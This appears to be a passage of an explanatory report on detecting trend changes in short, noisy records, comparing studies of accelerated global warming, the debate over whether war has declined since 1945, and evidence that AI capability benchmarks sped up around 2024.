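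They also calculated how large a surge would have to be for their test to detect it. The warming rate after 2012 would have had to more than double, to 0.039°C a year. For a surge beginning in 2015, the required increase was 133%. For one beginning in 2010, it was 84% with data up to 2024, falling to 58% by 2030 and 39% by 2040. Warming could therefore have sped up by half without the test detecting it, so the title's "not detectable yet" is accurate.

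When Beaulieu and colleagues fitted their model to the data up to 2022, the 2023 temperature was above the 99th percentile of the forecast in all four records. A single point can be very unlikely under the old trend while the evidence for a new trend remains weak.

Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), reached a different answer with almost the same test. They first repeated the analysis with 2024 added, and the result still missed 95% confidence. Then they removed three natural sources of variation: El Niño (a periodic warming of the Pacific that raises global temperatures), volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. All three have their own measurements, separate from the temperature record. Their model was

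temperature = smooth trend + volcanic effect + El Niño effect + solar effect + noise

They estimated a smooth trend, fitted the remainder to the three measured factors with suitable delays, subtracted the fitted effects from the temperatures, and repeated the cycle until the results stopped changing.

The search found a changepoint in 2013 or 2014 in all five adjusted temperature records, with over 99% confidence. Temperatures then rose by 0.34 to 0.42°C a decade, compared with about 0.2°C a decade since the 1970s. Without the data from 2023 and 2024, two of the five records still showed a changepoint with at least 95% confidence.

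The gain came from reducing the noise. Halving the noise helps a test as much as quadrupling the amount of data, and it doesn't require waiting decades. Just as climate analysts adjust for El Niño, AI analysts can adjust for factors such as hours of agent use and changes of test suite, if somebody has measured them. The risk is that an analyst can try many adjustments and keep the one that produces a changepoint. Foster and Rahmstorf are unlikely to have done this, because they had published the same basic adjustment in 2011, when it showed no acceleration (Lenssen 2026, *How robust is our accelerometer?*).

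Lenssen considers the methods generally sound but notes that the tests treat the adjustment as exact. Nobody knows precisely how much of a warm year's heat El Niño caused, and Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge that some of its effect on 2023 and 2024 may remain, so the true confidence is probably lower than 99%. Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, was still less sure of an acceleration when Live Science covered the new result in *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*. However, in comments that the Science Media Centre collected on the 2024 paper, one scientist noted that independent satellite and ocean measurements, which fluctuate less from year to year, already showed the Earth heating faster.

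The shape of the change is less certain than its existence. Foster and Rahmstorf also fitted a smooth curve, which fit better than the straight line with over 98% confidence. But the curve puts the current rate at only 0.25 to 0.29°C a decade, and they write that the curve and the bend "cannot both be right". Slopes measured over moving ten-year windows agree better with the bend. Rejecting the straight line was enough to show that warming had sped up, but a forecast for 2040 depends heavily on which of the two models is correct.

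Whether the faster warming continues also depends on its cause, which Foster and Rahmstorf did not analyse. The leading candidate is cleaner air, since pollution particles reflect sunlight and had been hiding some of the warming. Once most of that pollution is gone, its removal can't keep adding to the warming rate. Lenssen thinks any trustworthy prediction depends on understanding the mechanism, because a changepoint test describes only the years already in the record.

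## The dispute over whether war has declined

Researchers who ask whether war has declined since 1945 are looking for a regime change in a record that one war can dominate. In the Correlates of War dataset, which most researchers in this dispute use, the smallest wars killed 1,000 people in battle and the Second World War killed 16,634,907.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker started the current round of the argument in 2011 with *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. In a passage that National Geographic quotes, he wrote that almost all the global trends in violence, from families up to nations, "point downward". Part of his case is the long peace, the historian John Lewis Gaddis's name for the absence of war between great powers since 1945. Pinker extends the term to the absence of war between developed states. Even with that extension, the long peace is a much narrower claim than "war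 has declined", which several of his critics tested.

### Richardson's two regularities

The statistical work goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who studied the wars of 1820–1945. He concluded that wars start roughly as a Poisson process, with the same chance of a new one every year, and that their sizes follow a power law.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested both claims on 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. According to his *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), new wars came 1.91 years apart on average, and the gaps as a whole fit a Poisson process well. The longest gap was 18 years, though, which a Poisson process with that average would produce in only about 1% of records this long.

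A power law for sizes means

probability density at size x = C × x^(−α), for x above some minimum

where C makes the probabilities add up to 1 and α is the exponent. The share of wars larger than x is then (x / minimum)^(−(α − 1)). Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, estimated α at 1.53, for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. With that exponent, wars above any given size are 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that size. About one war in 61 that passes 7,061 deaths would reach the size of the Second World War.

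War deaths have a heavy tail, meaning that a few wars account for most of the total. In Richardson's data, as Pinker summarises them, about 2% of the wars caused 80% of the deaths. Clauset compares this with human height. If heights followed a power law with the real average of 1.7 metres, 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

### Why the average never settles

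Wars can be sorted into bands by size, each covering sizes ten times larger than the last. With an exponent of 1.53, each band has 3.4 times fewer wars than the one below, but each war is ten times as deadly, so the band adds about three times as many deaths. This growth continues without limit, so the theoretical average number of deaths per war is infinite, as it is for any exponent below 2.

The average war size in a real record keeps growing as the record gets longer, because a longer record is likely to include a rarer, larger war. With an exponent of 1.53, doubling the number of wars raises the typical average by about 85%. For thin-tailed quantities such as height, doubling the sample keeps the average roughly the same and makes it more precise.

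Long gaps between very large wars can occur by chance, even if the underlying risk stays the same. If each war above the cutoff has a 1 in 61 chance of matching the Second World War, there is a 61% chance that none of the next 30 will. Somebody who averaged the deaths over those 30 wars would then see an apparent collapse in violence. The effect is worse if the quiet period starts right after the largest war on record, because every later war is then smaller by definition. Taleb, in *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, calls the apparent drop after 1945 a "natural optical illusion after a large deviation".

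### Cirillo and Taleb against Pinker

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, assembled 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They counted civilians as well as soldiers and included some mass killings by dictatorships. The tail was again very heavy, equivalent to an exponent of about 1.67 in the formula above.

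An infinite average can't be literally true, since no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb handle this by stretching the scale of war sizes before fitting a curve:

φ(Y) = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

Here Y is the number of deaths in a conflict, L is the number in the smallest conflict considered and H is the world's population. For nearly all real wars φ(Y) is almost equal to Y, but it goes to infinity as Y approaches H. They fit an unbounded heavy-tailed distribution to the values of φ(Y) and then convert back to deaths, which gives a finite average. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, with every conflict scaled up to today's population, the average in the record is 17.7 million deaths. Their estimate of the true average is 36.9 million, about twice as high, because the largest possible wars haven't happened yet.

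They also found that conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, and that the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. They conclude that sixty years without such a conflict is far too short a period to show a decline. At a constant rate of one per 93 years, the chance of seeing none in sixty years is 52%.

Cirillo and Taleb are right that the recent peace is weak evidence that war has declined, but they sometimes claim more. They write that the data are "not in favor (nor against) a structural change", yet their abstract says the statistics are "at variance" with the long peace, which can't be true if the data favour neither side. Cirillo kept to the more careful claim in his part of the survey *Forecasting* (2020), writing that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically".

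The 93-year average is also doubtful. Of the 565 conflicts, 504 took place after 1500, an imbalance that Cirillo and Taleb attribute to poor records of earlier periods. They think historians are unlikely to have missed the largest wars, but if historians did miss some, the true average wait is shorter and the recent quiet is more surprising. Scaling old wars up to today's population cuts the average wait to 35 years and the chance of sixty quiet years to 18%.

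Michael Spagat, an economist who studies war deaths, and Pinker objected that nobody can rule out a change after 1945 without comparing the periods just before and after that date. Spagat and his co-author van Weezel illustrate this with a coin that lands heads half the time for 500 tosses and 30% of the time for the next 65. All 565 tosses together would typically include 13 too few heads, which is about one standard deviation and too small to notice. The last 65 tosses alone would be more than three standard deviations off. A model can therefore fit two thousand years of data and still miss a large change in the last seventy.

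Pinker, in *Fooled by Belligerence*, had answered an earlier essay of Taleb's in which Taleb made a similar argument. He pointed out that his book covers heavy tails at length, and that it repeatedly denies that major wars have become impossible. The long peace, he wrote, is a fact about the past that needs an explanation. He accepted that luck is one candidate but gave several reasons to doubt it:

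- Wars between great powers and developed states had fallen essentially to zero, not just become somewhat rarer.
- Conquest of territory had almost vanished as an aim and result of war.
- Conscription, length of military service and military spending as a share of GDP had all fallen.
- Developed states no longer discussed war with one another as a live option.

Most of these are facts about how states behave between wars, so a list of wars and death tolls can't confirm or refute them. Pinker adds that scholars had made many of these observations more than three decades earlier. If so, the years since then are a fairer test than the whole period from 1945, because nobody had chosen the category to fit them. But this period is shorter, so chance could more easily explain the absence of great-power wars. Suppose, for illustration, that such wars had previously come once every 25 years on average.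 The chance of none between Gaddis's article in 1986 and 2022 would then be about a quarter.

### Clauset's simulated histories

Clauset's 2018 paper is the most direct attempt to estimate how often luck alone would produce a long peace. He calls a war "large" if it is among the deadliest quarter of the 95 wars in his data, which means at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars | Average time between them |
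|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10.1 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | Just under 3 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The postwar period was more peaceful than the decades before it, but mainly in comparison with 1914–1939. The rate of large wars was only slightly lower than in the nineteenth century.

Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying odds never change, to see what chance alone would produce. In the simplest of his three models, he kept the real starting years of the 95 wars and gave each one a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes, with repeats allowed. The other two models let the simulated histories vary more, and the conclusions were similar. Most simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the long peace. Periods as violent as 1914–1939 weren't rare either.

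A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. If 24 large wars occur at a constant rate over 181 years, the chance that five or fewer occur in the last 64 years is about 10%. The evidence for a change is weaker than this figure suggests, because people chose the dividing date after seeing the data.

Clauset then asked how long the peace would have to last to become statistically significant, meaning that 95% of the simulated histories contain more large wars than the real record. He extended both into the future, assuming that real large wars continued to occur once every 12.8 years, and found that this would take another 100 to 140 years. Even if no large war had followed 2003, it would have taken only a few decades less. In changepoint terms, this wait is the detection delay for a halving of the rate, and it is longer than any government can plan for.

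The result does limit how big the change was. If the rate of large wars had fallen by 90% after 1939, the chance of five or more by 2003 would have been under 1%. A 50% fall is easily consistent with the data. If nothing has changed, Clauset's model gives a 43% chance of at least one war the size of the Second World War in the next hundred years.

He finds this stability hard to explain, since population, weapons and the number of states have all changed enormously. Opposite changes may have cancelled out. Europe became peaceful after 1945 while wars grew more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. A constant worldwide rate would then hide two regime changes, and a forecaster interested in only one region would be wrong to use it.

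### Studies that find a changepoint

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, reached a different answer from the same 95 wars. They fitted a model of the full range of war sizes, not only the extreme tail, and searched for the date that best divided the record instead of fixing one beforehand. The best candidate was 1950, the year the Korean War began, with smaller wars afterwards.

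The date of the change is uncertain. An earlier version of the analysis put the clearest change in 1965, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. Hjort told the research magazine Apollon that it could also have been 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War, though he still saw a clear difference between before and after. Slides from a University of Oslo talk show a significant drop in the upper quartile of war sizes (p = 2.2%) but not in the median. So if something changed, it was mainly the size of the larger wars.

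In *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020) allowed for several changepoints. Many standard methods look for a change in the average or the variance, which does not work with a tail this heavy. On simulated data with one true changepoint, one common method reported at least 50. The researchers instead used a version of PELT that compares the full distribution of sizes in each stretch and gives extra weight to the tail. They ran it with two different penalties for adding changepoints and put most trust in the dates found with both.

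Using two penalties was sensible because each produces many false alarms on its own. On simulated records with no change, the stricter penalty still produced at least one changepoint about 45% of the time, and the other produced three or more in over 60% of cases. Requiring the two to agree should remove many of these false alarms, and a date that only one penalty selects deserves little confidence.

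Fagan and colleagues used two datasets, Correlates of War and a revised list by the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, and included civil wars. The table shows every date that either penalty selected.

| Dataset | Total battle deaths | Deaths relative to world population |
|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War | 1913, 1946 | 1883, 1912, 1952, 1956, 1994 |
| Gleditsch | 1912, 1936, 1946, 1994 | 1840, 1936, 1946, 1994 |

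With either penalty, the analysis found changepoints in 1913 and 1946 for total deaths in the Correlates of War data. In Gleditsch's data, the best-supported changepoint was 1994, for deaths relative to population. Fagan and colleagues suspect that the 1950s changepoint in the population-adjusted data comes from a sharp change in population growth, not from war.

The 1913 and 1946 changepoints mark the start and end of an exceptionally violent period. They support the long peace as a decline from that period, but don't by themselves show that the world was more peaceful after 1946 than before 1913. Clauset's counts of large wars follow the same pattern. A forecaster who accepts these changepoints should compare the present with the nineteenth century as well as with 1914–1945, which makes the improvement look much smaller.

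*Pi-Change* (2026) reports a reanalysis of the same kind of data using an algorithm that accepts prior information about likely dates of change. With the two world wars entered as plausible changepoints, the algorithm kept the two main breaks and dropped several that ordinary PELT had found. This suggests that some of the other breaks were noise. The result is weak evidence for the two main breaks, because the prior information steered the algorithm towards them.

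Spagat and van Weezel ran simpler tests on Gleditsch's list, which has 362 wars up to 1945 and 212 from then until 2007. They measured size as battle deaths per 100,000 of world population. The Second World War killed 781 per 100,000, and no later war came close. If each war still had the old 1 in 362 chance of being that large, the probability of none in 212 would be

(1 − 1/362)^212 = 0.56

so its absence means almost nothing. Lowering the threshold to the size of the First World War, at 499, brings the probability down to 0.31. At 52, the size of the American Civil War, it is 0.17. Slightly below that comes the second phase of the Chinese Civil War, which the list places after 1945, and the probability goes back up to 0.47.

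Spagat and van Weezel then moved the dividing line to 1950, which put the Chinese Civil War and the Korean War on the earlier side. All eight of the largest wars by this measure now came before the line, and many of the tests gave p-values below 5%, some below 1%. If about two thirds of the wars began before 1950, the chance that all eight of the largest did is about 4%. But the result depended largely on the choice of date, since it changed when two wars that broke out within five years of each other moved to the earlier side. They concluded that very large wars have probably become rarer since 1950, but that there is too little data to say much about wars on the scale of the world wars.

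A longer line of work looks at a person's risk of dying in battle. *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett, 2006) used revised figures for 1900–2002 and found that this risk fell after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. Because the figures start in 1900, the two world wars take up a large share of the comparison period.

### How often wars start and how far they escalate

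In his 2019 book *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller asked separately how often states start conflicts and how deadly those conflicts become, and he found different answers to the two questions.

In an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), Braumoeller reports that the median rate of conflict initiation quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, leaving aside jumps during the world wars. It then fell by more than half. His project page, *Trends in International Warfare*, connects these rates to the international order of the time. This is evidence of regime changes in both directions, and it doesn't fit a steady decline or a constant rate.

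He found no significant change in the deadliness of wars since 1815, only a slight increase that could easily be chance. This worried him more than the rate, because it implies that the next war is as likely as ever to become catastrophic. "Nothing has changed. And that scares the hell out of me," he told the Mershon Center at Ohio State University. The center's article attributes apparent declines in both initiation and severity to luck, which seems to conflict with what the book says about initiation.

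A review on PRIO's website accepts Braumoeller's findings on war initiation but says he makes a weak case that war sizes have not changed. He had fitted separate power laws to war sizes before and after the Second World War and could not reject the hypothesis that the two exponents were the same.

Such a test could easily miss a tenfold fall in the risk people care about most, that of a war as large as the Second World War. The standard error of a fitted exponent α is roughly (α − 1) / √n, where n is the number of wars above the cutoff. With 25 wars in each period and an exponent of 1.53, the difference between the two exponents has a standard error of about 0.15, so a difference smaller than 0.3 would usually look like noise. But if the exponent rose from 1.53 to 1.83, the chance that a war above the cutoff would reach the size of the Second World War would fall from one in 61 to one in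 630.

### Why the answers differ

| Study | Wars covered | Measure of size | Dividing date | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb | 565 conflicts of most kinds over 2,000 years | Total deaths, and scaled to today's population | None | No trend |
| Clauset | 95 interstate wars, 1823–2003 | Total battle deaths | Second World War | No significant change |
| Nygård and colleagues | 95 interstate wars | Total battle deaths | Found by search | Smaller wars after 1950 |
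| Fagan and colleagues | Interstate, civil and other wars | Total, and relative to population | Several, found by search | Changes around 1913 and 1946, possibly 1994 |
| Spagat and van Weezel | 574 interstate and civil wars, 1816–2007 | Relative to population | 1945 and 1950 | Fewer very large wars since 1950 |

For the period before 1920, the Correlates of War dataset in practice counts a country as a state only if it had diplomatic relations with Britain and France, which excludes the three Anglo-Afghan wars, among others. Gleditsch's list corrects this and has 136 interstate wars, compared with 95 in Correlates of War. Spagat and van Weezel still got similar results from both. Including civil wars affected their results more, mostly because it gave them more data.

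Dividing war deaths by world population greatly affects whether war appears to have declined. A war that killed a million people in 1850 killed about 80 out of every 100,000 people alive. A war with the same death toll in 2000 would have killed about 16. Even if the distribution of total deaths per war had stayed the same for two centuries, deaths per head would have fallen about fivefold. Spagat and van Weezel say that their evidence for a decline largely disappears without the population adjustment.

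Clauset and Spagat could both be correct, because the right measure depends on the question. Deaths per head are the right measure for estimating a person's chance of dying in a war, while total deaths are better for judging whether governments have become less likely to fight enormous wars. Clauset objects to dividing by world population because doing so assumes that everybody contributes equally to violence, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier.

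They also differ on what to assume by default. Clauset assumes no change unless the data rule it out. They don't, but they don't rule out a modest decline either. The five large wars of 1940–2003 are about 5.7 times more probable at a rate of one per 12.8 years than at the earlier rate of one per 6.2. This Bayes factor is the maximum for any new rate, because the 12.8-year figure comes from the same data. Spagat and van Weezel suggest a more extreme hypothesis, that wars with more than 5 million battle deaths became almost impossible after 1945, and nothing since then has contradicted it.

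### The record since 2022

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group that counts deaths in organised violence, initially estimated about 237,000 deaths for 2022, roughly double the year before. Most of the increase came from the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine. For 2024 it recorded 61 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since its data begin in 1946.

The number of conflicts is hard to reconcile with a general decline of war. But most of the 61 were civil conflicts, and the program counts any conflict that causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year. A record number of small conflicts is weak evidence of how likely a very large one is, and Braumoeller insisted on keeping the two questions separate.

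Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a better test of Clauset's model, because he had fixed his definition of a large war before it happened. It appears to be the only interstate war to start between 2004 and 2024 that passes his threshold of 26,625 battle deaths. At the old rate of one per 6.2 years, the expected number of such wars in those 21 years is 3.4, and the chance of exactly one is 11%. At the postwar rate of one per 12.8 years, the figures are 1.6 and 32%. These years are therefore weak evidence for the lower rate, favouring it by a factor of about 2.8, even though they include the largest European war since 1945.

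The war in Ukraine also does not overturn Spagat and van Weezel's conclusion. Even 250,000 battle deaths there would be about 3 per 100,000 people worldwide, compared with about 36 for the Korean War.

It does more damage to Pinker's reasons for thinking the long peace wasn't luck. Two of them were that conquest of territory had nearly vanished and that developed states no longer planned for war with one another. In *Fooled by Belligerence* he listed a Russian invasion of Europe among the events whose chances had presumably fallen. The core of his claim, that great powers no longer fight each other directly, still holds, but some of the evidence he used to explain it does not.

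### What carries over to other rare events

The waiting-time argument applies to any event that arrives at a constant average rate. If such events come once every T years on average, the chance of seeing none for t years is e^(−t/T). That chance falls below 5% when the quiet lasts three times the average wait. Thirty quiet years are therefore good evidence that a once-a-decade disaster has become rarer, but equally good evidence about a once-a-century disaster would take three hundred years.

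If a process stays the same, there is an even chance that at least one of the next 20 events will be larger than all of the previous 20, whatever the shape of the distribution. With a thin tail, the new record is usually only slightly larger than the old one, but with war's exponent of 1.53, the first event to break the record has about a 30% chance of being more than ten times as large. In a heavy-tailed process, even a record broken by a wide margin is therefore poor evidence of a regime change. Counting how many events pass each of several fixed thresholds is more useful than comparing averages.

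These calculations depend on knowing the tail of the distribution, which requires a long record. Two centuries of wars include two world wars, but a few years of AI incidents may include nothing comparable, and nobody can estimate the exponent for catastrophic events from a list of minor ones. A process that has run for a few years is also more likely to be changing than one that has run for two hundred.

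Nuclear deterrence is the clearest example of evidence that isn't in the record of past wars. A forecaster in 1960 knew that a war between the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy both countries, and that both governments knew it. This was a good reason to expect fewer such wars, though the fifteen years since 1945 could hardly have confirmed or refuted that expectation. Nuclear weapons may make a great-power war less likely but the worst possible one far deadlier, and Pinker and Taleb agree that both can be true.

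The series contains so little information that the answer depends largely on judgements about mechanisms. The factor of 5.7 in favour of a halved rate is generous, but even with it, someone who thought before seeing the data that deterrence and trade had an 80% chance of halving the rate of large wars would end up at about 96%, while someone who gave it 20% would end up at about 59%. Studying how crises between nuclear powers ended without war would be a better way to narrow that gap than waiting a century for more data. Other kinds of rare event need their own evidence about mechanisms, because deterrence affects governments that fear retaliation, not earthquakes or software faults.

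## Whether AI progress sped up in 2024

Records of AI capability cover only a few years, but new models arrive every few weeks, and no single model dominates the series the way the Second World War dominates a count of battle deaths. Changepoint tests therefore have more evidence to use in the AI data than in the war data.

METR published its first trend in March 2025. It measured frontier models (the best available at their release) back to GPT-2 in 2019 and found that their time horizons doubled about every seven months. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) note in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that an exponential curve fitted closely, with an R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) of 0.98. METR's researchers also noticed that horizons had grown faster among the newest models, with a doubling time for 2024 that looked more like four months. Ho and colleagues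 express this as a speed-up of 1.75 times. Only about half a dozen models supported the faster rate, but the difference matters for forecasts because, over three years, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 35, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 512.

### Dating the bend

Epoch AI looked for a changepoint in the ECI, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that set a new record, then tried 5,000 candidate dates, fitting two straight lines that met at each date. The fit was best with the changepoint at 8 April 2024.

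| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before, in ECI points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope after divided by slope before | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The same method put the bend in METR's time horizons in October 2024, with a speed-up of only 40%.

The bent line had the better BIC, by a margin that Epoch AI converts to a Bayes factor of 5.7. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 points 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, the bent line had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples. Adding the bend cuts the squared error by just over 40%. If the noise is independent and the analyst can search for the best date for the bend, a trend with no bend would produce a cut that large in about one series in twenty. This is decent evidence of a bend, though far from overwhelming. Epoch AI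 notes that it did not test a smooth exponential curve, so the speed-up may have been gradual.

At 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, the two slopes correspond to doubling times of 7.2 and 3.9 months, close to METR's seven and four. This match is weaker evidence than it appears because the conversion rate comes from models that are in both series. Ho and colleagues also found that their capability scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, so the two measures should count as rather less than two independent pieces of evidence.

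### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more thorough test, because it judges each curve by how well it predicts models that it has not yet seen. It uses four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks
- a similar index built from WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

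Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, and another was a line with at most one bend. A third, the "reasoning split", consisted of two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. The other five curves steepen gradually. The most extreme of these is the hyperbola

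y = a + b / (t₀ − t)

which goes to infinity at the date t₀.

Epoch AI also prepared four versions of the data, since the choice of models can create an apparent speed-up. The first used the record-setting models, the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the third used the best score available on each day. The fourth drew a straight line from each record to the next, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

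The test is called expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured how badly it predicted all the later data. It then added one more data point, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the series. Epoch AI decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their prediction error over the six months following each fit. This procedure doesn't automatically favor flexible curves, because an extra parameter that only fits noise makes the predictions worse.

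The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Across these three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump (a step change) and then improved two to three times as fast as the others (a slope change). For WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

One weakness is that Epoch AI chose its list of curves in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to have done well. Cross-validation penalizes a curve for fitting noise, but it can't correct for including a curve because of hindsight. As a partial check, Epoch AI looked at scores up to September 2026 and found that the frontier had kept rising in a straight line, at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

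The gap between these two lines also explains why the best single bend falls in April 2024, months before the first reasoning model. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at 132.6. The difference of nearly 5 points equals about nine months of progress at the old pace. A continuous line with one bend can't reproduce that jump, so it has to steepen earlier. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the other in February 2024.

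The scores of non-reasoning models didn't rise steadily either. Their best score rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by 10 points up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. GPT-4's score is uncertain by four or five points in each direction, so the flat stretch may be noise. If it is real, something was already speeding up non-reasoning models before reasoning models existed. Epoch AI concedes that the split between the two kinds of model isn't clean, because several changes came within a few months of one another. Developers were using more computing power to run models and doing more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what succeeded. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one cause.

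### Why nobody can name the growth rate

For any single measure, several of the gradually steepening curves predicted about as well as the reasoning split. To estimate how close they were, Epoch AI left out each data point in turn, or a tenth of the series for daily data, and checked whether a different curve then predicted best. It kept every curve that beat the overall best one in at least 5% of these trials, and describes the method as approximate.

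The curves are hard to separate because they differ so little over the period with data. Suppose one index gains a steady 14 points a year, while another starts at 11 points a year and speeds up evenly to 17 over two years. Both gain 28 points in that time and are never more than 1.5 points apart. The error bars on a recent frontier model are about 3 points either way, so a forecaster could not tell the two patterns apart from the data. If both patterns continue, they will be 4.5 points apart after one more year and 12 points apart after two. A forecaster can therefore be confident that progress has been faster since 2024 than before, but have little idea whether it is getting faster now.

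### How soon a test would notice

The 2024 speed-up is visible with two years of hindsight. Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would detect another speed-up. They simulated histories with hundreds of models and about 30 benchmarks, gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and made capabilities accelerate at a chosen date. They then fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models and counted a detection when the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold.

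With moderate noise and all models accelerating, they detected a doubled rate within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, a fourfold or eightfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a twofold one.

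This speed comes with a high rate of false alarms. In simulated histories with no acceleration, the method flagged one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, an alarm at the average false-alarm rate would have a Bayes factor of only 1 / 0.38, or 2.6. That would raise a 20% prior probability of acceleration to about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. The simulations probably also overstate the method's performance, since they assume independent noise, which is unlikely for real models.

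On the real scores, the method put the break in April 2024 and estimated a speed-up of 1.95 times. This was just below the threshold of 2, so by their own rule Ho and colleagues did not detect the acceleration. A speed-up of 1.95 times is not meaningfully different from one of 2, and a yes-or-no verdict discards most of the information in the estimate.

### Scales without natural units

Every result so far assumes that a one-point gain on the scale represents the same amount of progress in 2022 as in 2026. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, disputes this, arguing that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. Stretching part of the scale can create or remove a bend in the trend without changing the ranking of models. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes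 and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but on a logarithmic scale it was about 1.3 doublings.

The essay also suggests how a single artefact could have made progress appear to speed up in both series in 2024. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are single small software actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs with many steps. If a job needs 20 steps to go right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes it 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes it 54% of the time. The same improvement therefore adds 2 percentage points on the short tasks and 18 on the long ones. A model series that improved steadily would seem to speed up when it moved from the short tasks to the long ones, and METR's scores do steepen at about that point.

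The ECI went through a similar transition, with many new benchmarks appearing from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. According to the essay, these separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. If test developers and model developers turned to reasoning at the same time, the two indices could agree because both are distorted in the same way.

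The ECI is partly protected from this distortion because its formula gives each benchmark its own slope, so a sharper test need not inflate the scores. The distortion would have to come from a shift in the mix of skills the index measures. METR's formula has no separate slope for each task, so the time horizon is more vulnerable. The essay calls the evidence for this account "far from conclusive". WeirdML's straight line is consistent with the account, but equally consistent with Epoch AI's explanation that developers had not trained models for that kind of test.

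Nguyen and Fithian provide a partial reply. They estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human working time, and after rescaling, their results were almost identical to METR's curve. The flat stretch they found between 2 and 30 minutes is therefore unlikely to have produced the bend. However, their method also gives every task the same slope, so it can't rule out the distortion the essay describes.

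Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers train towards the benchmarks they advertise. They compared models' scores on benchmarks that leading developers report with scores on those they don't. Models did better on the reported benchmarks by the equivalent of two to three months of progress, a gap small enough to arise by chance. Deliberate gaming is therefore unlikely to explain a doubling in the rate of progress, but unreported benchmarks could still reflect the general shift towards reasoning.

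How much the objection matters depends on the forecast. It is a serious problem for the claim that AI became more intelligent at twice the old rate, since nobody has a unit of intelligence. It matters much less for predicting when models will complete day-long programming tasks. That prediction relies on the trend in time horizons, and the trend since 2024 has predicted time horizons better than the old trend, whatever caused the change.

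### Mathematics, code and everything else

The three measures that sped up are weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics. Developers target these subjects, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work without checkable answers.

WeirdML is the only one of the four measures that could have confirmed this, and it is weak evidence. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change in slope. WeirdML is also still a coding benchmark, so a straight line there is little evidence about progress in law or management.

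METR's November 2026 update includes tasks that call for judgement. As Newsroom America reports, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results cover only 2026, and without results from the same tests in 2023, they can't show whether the pace of improvement in judgement changed after 2024.

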